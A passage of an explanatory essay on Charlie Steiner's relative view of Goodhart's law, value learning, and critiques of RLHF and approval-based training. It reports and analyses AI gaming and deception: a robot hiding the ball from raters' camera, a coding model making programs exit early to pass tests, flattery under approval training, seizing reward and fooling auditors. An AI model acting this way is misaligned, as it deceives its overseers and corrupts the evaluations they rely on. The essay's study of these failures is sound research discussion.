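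An AI can also fail by resolving conflicting moral intuitions badly. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every close moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Each decision might be defensible, since people's intuitions are evenly balanced, but people would object to the tie-breaker. This failure is hard to describe in terms of Absolute Goodhart, because a person with a single utility function would have no such conflicts.

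Steiner sees the change as "a huge opportunity" because people can compare two models, whereas nobody can compare a model with V. Comparing models is still difficult, since one that uses sensations and one that uses parts of the day have no units in common. Steiner lists translating between them as an unsolved problem.

Recent work mostly keeps the absolute version. Neth's 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximizing a proxy utility function is harmful, and describes measures such as GDP and step counts as related to the value we care about but incomplete. Maier and colleagues add that training may fail to produce a system that pursues the objective its developers specified, however good the specification is. Steiner's restatement doesn't address this problem. Even if everyone agreed on how they wanted an AI to model them, developers would still have to get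 it to act on that model.

### Averaging and the strange meal

Steiner wants an AI to keep the world within the domain of validity of our preferences, the range of situations in which reasonable models of those preferences roughly agree. To show why an AI might leave that range, he imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, but the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10.

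Suppose the alternative is an ordinary meal that all ten models rate 7. The strange meal's average rating is (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, so an AI that compares averages will serve it. Its median rating is 2, so an AI that compares medians will serve the ordinary meal.

Averaging would be correct if exactly one of the ten models were true, each were equally likely to be the true one, and their ratings used the same scale. You would then have a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000, which would justify the risk of probably getting a 2. You could still justify choosing the ordinary meal, but only if you thought the model that rated the other meal 1,000 had less than about a 0.5% chance of being true.

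Steiner rejects averaging because he doesn't think there is a hidden fact about which model is true. If he is unsure of a chess rule, he can settle the question by looking it up. Learning about fish would help him decide whether he cares about their suffering, but some uncertainty would remain even if he knew every fact about them. He thinks this is partly because the same facts can be used to build several different models of him. He feels free to handle this kind of uncertainty in a way that reflects what he wants, and he doesn't want an AI to act on one model's extremely high rating when the others give no clear rating.

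Steiner suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models, or penalizing options on which the models disagree, rather than simply taking the median. If nine models rated a meal 8 and one rated it −1,000, the median would still be 8, and the AI would ignore a serious warning. The unlimited scale also causes part of the original problem. If no rating could exceed 10, the strange meal would average 2.8 and lose.

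A commenter proposed doing this with an ensemble, several copies of a learner that start from different random settings, and treating their agreement as a sign of safety. An ensemble is easy to build, but the copies may agree because they share a mistake. Steiner's idea requires models that interpret people in different ways.

### Whether the account is circular

An AI is supposed to use meta-preferences to decide how to model people, but it has to model people to find out their meta-preferences. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner describes what it might mean for a smoker to want to quit. They might take a pill that would stop them smoking. They might have certain feelings about smoking and talk about it in certain ways. Or, if they were helping to train a powerful AI, they might change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. An AI that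 looked only at how the smoker talks and one that looked only at whether they would take the pill could reach different conclusions about the same person.

*Goodhart: Endgame* admits that its account is self-referential but calls this acceptable. People can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way "with no deep justification needed". The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out a similar regress in the ordinary use of Goodhart's law. Explaining why a proxy is bad means saying that it gives worse results, and any standard for judging those results will have its own Goodhart problems. So the ordinary use of the law, like Steiner's account, needs a standard that has no further justification.

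This is difficult in practice because the result depends on where the AI starts. An AI that begins with one model of you will learn certain meta-preferences, adjust its model to suit them, and then learn slightly different ones. In the talk, Steiner pictures this process as water flowing downhill. It might stop at a nearby lake, where you are still recognizably yourself but a little more consistent. Or it might run to the ocean, a dull state that many different starting points lead to, where nothing distinctive about you survives. Because people can change abruptly, he wasn't sure that "nearby" had a clear meaning.

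Some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable, since even the decision to learn from humans instead of from evolution has to be made there. But an AI that began with a terrible model could also settle into a state that it endorsed. Its endorsement alone is therefore little evidence that things have gone well, and people would need other reasons to trust the starting point. Steiner lists how simple that starting point can be as one of his unsolved problems.

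People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences, and so on without end, which raises the question of where to stop. One approach treats each level as generating the one below and looks for a point at which the whole process needs no change by its own standards. Steiner prefers to treat the higher levels as quickly shrinking corrections to a model of ordinary preferences. He points out that when you ask what someone would do if they were a better person, you rely on the rough idea you already have of what better people are like, rather than simulating years of self-improvement.

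Steiner's *Supervised learning and self-modeling* makes these preferences sound less mysterious. A person who cares about paperclips has a model of the world that includes the number of paperclips, and acts to change that number. A person who wishes they were more generous can do the same with a model that includes their own generosity. Steiner concedes that this account is too neat, because people also say they want to be different without meaning to act on it. Given a machine that could rewrite their brains, they might do something quite different from what they had said they wanted.

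Steiner proposed testing the idea on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In one experiment, the model would answer ethical questions, judge its own answers, and learn from the judgments. Steiner expected the training to exploit flaws in the judgments, but wanted to see someone try it.

### New technology and conflicting subagents

A commenter on the last post objected that because the future differs from the past, sometimes every option is off-distribution, especially if we want AIs to invent things. An AI that avoided all off-distribution options would be useless.

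Steiner's definition offers a partial answer. It depends on whether models of our preferences disagree, and they can agree about things that nobody has seen before. A new vaccine is unprecedented, but almost every reasonable model of a parent's preferences includes not wanting their child to catch the disease. The definition helps less with technologies that change people, such as the cyborg's implants, because the models disagree about them. If all the available futures involved such changes, an AI could still prefer the one that its most pessimistic models rated highest, but it couldn't stay inside the domain of validity.

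Another commenter suggested that an AI could invent cases on which reasonable models disagree and ask people about them. Steiner didn't trust the answers, because people contradict themselves when asked about the far future and haven't spent nearly enough time thinking about it. He assumes that a trustworthy AI would choose to avoid those situations. This could mean passing up something wonderful, but *Goodhart: Endgame* denies that an "indescribable heavenworld" is hidden where the models disagree. It says that the notion of human preferences breaks down there. That follows if preferences exist only within models, but someone who believes in a fixed target has no reason to accept it.

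Another commenter thought you could drop the word "model" from the discussion and say that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. In the trolley problem, for example, where you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, a wish to save lives conflicts with a wish not to kill. The commenter called this a subagent view, in which a mind contains several parts with their own goals.

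Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but thought the resemblance was shallow. People who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen, mostly distinct. He imagines something like 10,000 overlapping models, most of which are simple patterns that don't bargain with anyone. His two preferences about the trolley, for example, can't bargain to have the lever pushed one way for a while and then the other. The difference affects what an AI should do. If the conflicts were between real parts of the mind, the AI could find those parts and broker a deal. But some of Steiner's conflicts are between descriptions of the same behavior, and people have to say which descriptions they want the AI to use.

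### Stuart Armstrong's program

When asked to compare the sequence with Armstrong's work, Steiner said that its main ideas were "Stuart Armstrong ideas more than Charlie Steiner ideas". These included the ideas that human preferences are underdefined and that we can resolve this by picking something that seems good to us. Armstrong had also described Goodhart's law as model splintering for values. Splintering happens when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another, as "healthy" might for the cyborg.

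Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes using meta-preferences such as consistency and respect for the individual to extend our values to new situations. Where several extensions seem possible, it recommends "a conservative mix of them all" and accepts that there may be nothing more to learn. This is close to Steiner's advice about the meal. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart*, however, keeps the absolute version of Goodhart's law. It compares a proxy with a real objective and uses what we know about our uncertainty to reduce the damage.

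Armstrong's research agenda aims to produce a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis. The inputs are partial preferences, which are simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts these by level and, starting with the most abstract meta-preferences, uses each level to revise how it combines the next. Steiner commented that once you have specified a procedure and a model of the human, no "actual preferences" are left over for an AI to check itself against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesizing a utility function rather than learning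 one.

Steiner liked this agenda more than most proposals for value learning, but thought it specified too many parts by hand. Researchers in image recognition had spent years designing features by hand, and then large models with lots of computing power did better without them. He compared the agenda to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and steel behave. He also worried about starting with the most abstract meta-preferences, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI took them literally. The agenda has to rely on such statements because it collects judgments one at a time, without building an overall model of the person that could make them consistent.

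Armstrong wants to build imperfect models of people with existing tools, while Steiner is more interested in new technology that could learn the whole structure of those models. According to the commenter who asked for the comparison, Armstrong thinks the end product has to be a utility function, because a system that maximizes one has no reason to change its own goals. Steiner's AI would instead keep revising its model of what people want as it learned more about how they want to be modeled, which makes it more important to know where the revisions lead.

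## What Steiner's view implies for training methods and research choices

Steiner ends the sequence with four tests for other people's AI designs rather than a design of his own. A method should be sensitive to the broad range of human values, let people express their meta-preferences, be cautious about pushing the world off-distribution, and avoid doing obviously bad things.

In the sequence, Steiner imagines an AI that builds many models of a person and compares them. The methods he tests in *Goodhart: Endgame* don't do this. He accepts the difference because an engineering problem can have a different solution from the corresponding conceptual problem. For example, the physics of a chain reaction depends on the concentration of uranium-235, but engineers control a reactor with rods instead of changing its fuel.

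### Supervision, caution and imitation

The dolphin trainers could have avoided Goodhart's law by inspecting the whole pool before handing out any fish. The equivalent for an AI is an evaluation that is harder to fake than to pass honestly. Steiner thinks this works, though slowly, as long as people understand what the AI is doing. In one early experiment with human feedback, a robot meant to pick up a ball fooled the raters by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

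Supervision covers a wide range of values because people can give feedback on almost anything, though they can express less if they only rate finished proposals. How cautious this approach is depends on whether people notice when the world is becoming strange. Steiner is unsure how well it handles meta-preferences, since feedback might teach the AI to treat ratings as evidence of what people want, or the AI might never learn the kind of reasoning people would want it to use. Tools for seeing inside the AI would help, but they have to explain its thinking in the way people want it explained, which is much the same problem as value learning.

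Other proposals penalize side effects, stop an AI from gaining too much power, or make it optimize less hard, as a quantilizer does. These help make an AI more cautious but do little to prevent bad outcomes in familiar situations. A designer might therefore combine several methods, one for each test. Steiner thinks this approach fails for meta-preferences, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. A penalty on side effects usually has a few settings that people can understand and change, but if they object to what it counts as a side effect, making the penalty stronger or weaker won't help.

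An AI that imitates human reasoning, but faster and for longer, does best on the tests. It would share most human values, respond to some important meta-preferences and use human-like judgment about extremes. It would also avoid most obviously bad things better than humans do, which Steiner calls "not a ringing endorsement". But nobody knows how to build one, and the further it goes beyond human ability, the less its human-like parts guarantee about its overall behavior. Someone also has to decide what counts as better reasoning, which is again a question about meta-preferences.

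These are Steiner's judgments, and he offers no experiments to support them. Someone who believed in True Values could accept most of the tests, but the one about meta-preferences is distinctively his, and all three approaches have trouble with it.

### The case against RLHF

In December 2022, Steiner wrote a series of short takes, most of them about RLHF. His main complaint was that RLHF rewards whatever raters find convincing, whether or not it is true. He made the same complaint about debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and about iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants and a new AI learns from the answers. People make systematic mistakes and find some lies more attractive than the truth, so a smart AI trained on approval has an incentive "to do politics to you". Steiner doesn't count a method as a solution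 if it works only after humans become rational.

Steiner agrees that deception deserves study, but he sees no reason to keep an objective that encourages it while other researchers work on preventing it as a separate problem.

He also disliked what RLHF does to a language model. Before RLHF, the model predicts text with well-calibrated probabilities, so things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. RLHF makes it more like an agent that steers text toward high ratings. Steiner preferred conditioning, in which developers prefix each text with its rating and train the model to predict the whole sequence. To get a good answer, they prompt the model with a high rating.

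Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering and 90% are plain, and that raters give high marks to 80% of the flattering answers and 60% of the plain ones. A model conditioned on high marks would flatter 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13% of the time. RLHF optimizes for high marks directly, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The standard formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If *r* is the chance of a high mark and β is 0.05, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(4), about 55, and the model flatters 86% of the time. But with β at about 0.7, RLHF would give the same 13% as conditioning. So the advantage of conditioning over RLHF depends on how hard developers optimize.

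A commenter questioned the contrast on other grounds, pointing out that an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated samples seemed to lose variety just as RLHF models did, so the cause might be too much fine-tuning of any kind. Steiner admitted he didn't understand how OpenAI had trained that model, and that it was "sloppy" to describe RLHF as trying to get the highest possible score. He had already conceded that conditioning gives the model a harder problem and usually performs worse.

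The best defense of RLHF is that it doesn't have to be perfect. Another commenter argued that people will eventually fix any failure that leaves them alive and in charge, as they fix most things, through iteration and regulation. An AI might seize control of its own reward, but that could happen with any reward signal. Steiner partly agreed. He thought the AI probably wouldn't kill everyone if it never learned that interfering with its raters increases its reward. But he held RLHF to a higher standard, that training should reward the best behavior.

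Paul Christiano, who once led the OpenAI team that developed RLHF, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it is hard to work on more challenging alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. RLHF can also convey goals that are hard to write down. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip from about 900 human judgments, and did it more elegantly than one trained with a reward function that researchers had spent two hours writing.

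This defense is strong as long as people can recognize the failures they are supposed to fix. It is weaker against Steiner's main complaint, because a model that is good at winning approval will also be good at hiding its mistakes. Developers still have to work with a proxy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that no reward function is universally good for chatbots, and that as of 2026 many new projects use feedback from AI instead of people. AI feedback saves money, but it has its own errors that training can exploit.

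### Reinforcement learning on real-world problems

Steiner thought OpenAI's use of RLHF was a good sign in one way, since it showed that leading developers would adopt alignment research. It also suggested to him that they would "jam" reinforcement learning at real-world problems to make impressive products. OpenAI has since done this with codex-1, a coding agent announced in May 2025 and trained with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks.

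Steiner worried that a capable AI would learn about the process that rates it and start to manipulate that process. OpenAI reported a mild case in March 2025, when a model being trained on coding tasks learned to make programs quit early so that they passed without running all the tests. The evaluator was software, so the problem doesn't depend on human gullibility. But exploiting a bad test falls far short of taking over the computer that assigns the reward, which is the case he feared most.

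Steiner thought developers could safely use reinforcement learning to train a component with a limited job, but that using it to train the controller that directs everything else was dangerous. He also thought that an AI planning with a fixed, human-readable model of the world wouldn't learn to manipulate its evaluators. A commenter replied that the AI would exploit errors in that model instead.

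Steiner would rather get value learning right than build an AI that obeys even a foolish order to stop. Developers might hope that an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down, even if its training had gone wrong. Steiner thinks an AI that could recognize a conflict with humans and defer to them could also avoid doing what they find obviously bad.

### Learning values from language

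In a footnote to *How to solve deception and still fail* (2023), Steiner says that asking a language model what goodness is doesn't avoid the problem, even though its training data includes a great deal about right and wrong. If the model predicts human text, it will repeat people's mistakes, since they "tend to write nonsense". If it predicts text that people approve of, it has the same flaw as RLHF. Steiner admits that he may be too harsh, because near-future training and prompting could plausibly produce good behavior at a human level. His concern is with superintelligent AI, which would have to behave well in situations where no human has.

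*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes that admission more important. It argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had already gone far toward identifying human values, which alignment researchers had expected to be hard. Steiner's framework can accommodate this, because most everyday moral questions fall within the domain of validity, where reasonable models of people agree, and GPT-4 can answer them without choosing between interpretations. Its answers to them are weak evidence about what it would do with the cyborg.

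Steiner also wanted people to be able to correct how an AI interprets them. In his take on conditioning, he hoped models would learn to receive "meta-level feedback that directly affects generalization properties". For example, the smoker might tell an AI to stop treating late-night purchases as evidence of what they want. Ideally, the AI would then interpret other impulsive behavior differently too, rather than just stop buying cigarettes.

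Current models can do some of this. If you tell one how to interpret your requests, it will usually try to follow that guidance for the rest of the conversation. Developers also write general guidance of this kind. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that tells them to consider the goals behind a request, the standards a person hasn't mentioned, and the person's autonomy and long-term wellbeing. In Steiner's terms, these are meta-preferences in plain English.

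That goes well beyond what he could count on in 2022, but it only partly meets his test. Anthropic chose the instructions, and the people Claude interprets may want something else. A model can also follow an instruction in familiar cases without generalizing from it as its writers would. In 2022, Steiner praised an earlier method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers and learns from the criticism. He pointed out that an AI acting in the world would also have to reflect after training, when its actions could change its own hardware and software. He suggested studying this by giving language models outputs that affect the models themselves.

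### Honest approval of bad plans

*How to solve deception and still fail* argues that even if an AI told people the truth about its plans and people had the final say, things could still go badly if training had selected the AI for winning approval. True statements in the right order can persuade people of too many things. This can happen without the AI intending to manipulate anyone, because a process that keeps whichever AI people find most convincing will favor persuasive ones.

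This seems to require some standard above human approval, but Steiner has given up on True Values. He answers that approval is only one kind of evidence about what people value. Others are their behavior, their relationships, what they would conclude after healthy reflection, and what they will approve of later. Selecting hard for approval today can make it diverge from all the others. This is Relative Goodhart, because the AI satisfies one model of human values, present approval, at the expense of the rest.

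Some of the resulting mistakes would be simple, like Midas's, in which people overlook something they would have cared about. Others would involve plans that leave decisions for later, such as studying the world first and then following some procedure to choose the next step. People might approve such a plan without seeing that the procedure would gradually replace their values with something generic.

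Steiner thinks even careful auditors could be fooled, and he expects that he would be. He imagines auditing an AI that has a flawed model of human values and whose training included information about audits. Its plans intrigue him so much that he reconsiders his standards and approves of the AI more than he thought possible.

A commenter thought people would protect themselves by asking an honest AI which questions they would regret asking, and how to avoid asking them. Another replied that nobody can entirely avoid misleading people, since any statement will make some of a listener's beliefs less accurate. To be usefully honest, an AI has to know which misunderstandings matter to people, and that requires some understanding of their values. The first commenter's plan might still work with an AI that understood people well enough, but it would then depend largely on value learning.

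Steiner mainly wants to challenge the widespread confidence that things will be fine as long as humans stay in control. He concedes that the post attacks a strawman, because nobody in AI safety plans to solve deception and then simply optimize for approval.

### What uncertainty estimates can catch

If an AI could tell when it was leaving the domain of validity, it could stop. For this reason, Steiner's *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* (2023) surveys methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks. He wanted an AI's concept of what is good to have error bars that widen as the concept stops making sense.

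Steiner tentatively judged ensembles the best way to measure uncertainty, using the disagreement among perhaps a dozen networks. When an input is unfamiliar, a network should still treat some answers as more likely than others, rather than being as uncertain as possible. If a network that reads handwritten digits is shown the letter B, it should give substantial probability to 8, perhaps some to a squashed 13, and little to 2.

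Steiner found the literature less relevant than he had hoped. Researchers usually distinguish randomness in the world from uncertainty that more data or more similar training runs would reduce. Steiner wanted to measure uncertainty about whether developers had chosen the right training procedure, or the right way of finding a concept inside the network. He compared this to communication, in that people use data and network design to tell an AI something, and the AI should be unsure how to interpret them. He admitted that he didn't yet know exactly what he wanted from such a measure.

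*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes an ensemble of reward models that start with different final layers, meant to make reinforcement learning more cautious where the models' scores differ. Mistakes the models share limit how much this helps. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the true value, an error common to all the models, and an error of its own. These parts are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. When one model scores an option at 4, its expected true value is 4/3, or about 1.3. If the average of four models is 4, the expected true value is 4/2.25, or about 1.8. Adding more models never raises it above 2, because averaging doesn't reduce the common error. Penalizing disagreement doesn't reduce that error either, because it shifts all the scores equally.

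Experiments on over-optimization need something to stand in for V. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues generated small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a true reward. They created proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The percentage depends on the environments they chose, so it isn't an estimate for commercial AI.

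In their geometric explanation, the possible ways of behaving form a many-sided solid, and training on the proxy moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too. When the path hits a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, which may lower the true reward. The risk grows as the path hits more walls.

Karwowski and colleagues used this to work out when to stop training, and proved that their rule avoids the fall. They also derived a training method that maximizes the worst case over the rewards that might be true, which resembles Steiner's advice to favor pessimistic models. Both depend on knowing roughly how far the proxy could be from the true reward, which experimenters can specify in a simulation. The results therefore support caution as a remedy, but they can't show whether people have a true reward.

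### Dual-use research

Research that makes AI easier to direct often makes it more useful, and so may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (Steiner, 2023) compares research to a game in which players unlock technologies, each of which makes others easier to reach. Whether a piece of research does good depends on its place in this network of technologies.

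Suppose dangerous superintelligent AI is ten years away and a safe version is twelve. A new technique brings the dangerous version one year closer and the safe version four years closer, so the safe one arrives first, in eight years. If the safe version had been twenty years away, the dangerous one would still arrive first, and a year sooner than without the technique.

Steiner advises researchers to think a few steps ahead about what their work would make possible, though he says there are few general rules for this. His main example is RLHF, which helped OpenAI in ways that might indirectly hasten superintelligence, but which people mostly want for its intended purpose of getting AI to do what they ask. Its effect also depends on what would have happened without it. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant thought that someone else would probably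 have developed RLHF, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have found something equally good.

One commenter on Steiner's post thought "dual use" was the wrong name, because the danger comes from any research that makes AI more capable, whatever people use it for. A 2026 position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, uses the term in its more usual sense, arguing that methods for preventing harmful output also help governments and others censor and manipulate.

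The more serious objection was that people disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In the comments on the dual-use post, Steiner replied that his picture can include uncertainty about the network, but that he had no "silver bullet" for disagreement. He said researchers should consider other people's views, both as evidence and for practical reasons, but should sometimes go ahead anyway. If everyone follows this advice, the most optimistic researcher may decide for the rest, because only one of them has to publish.
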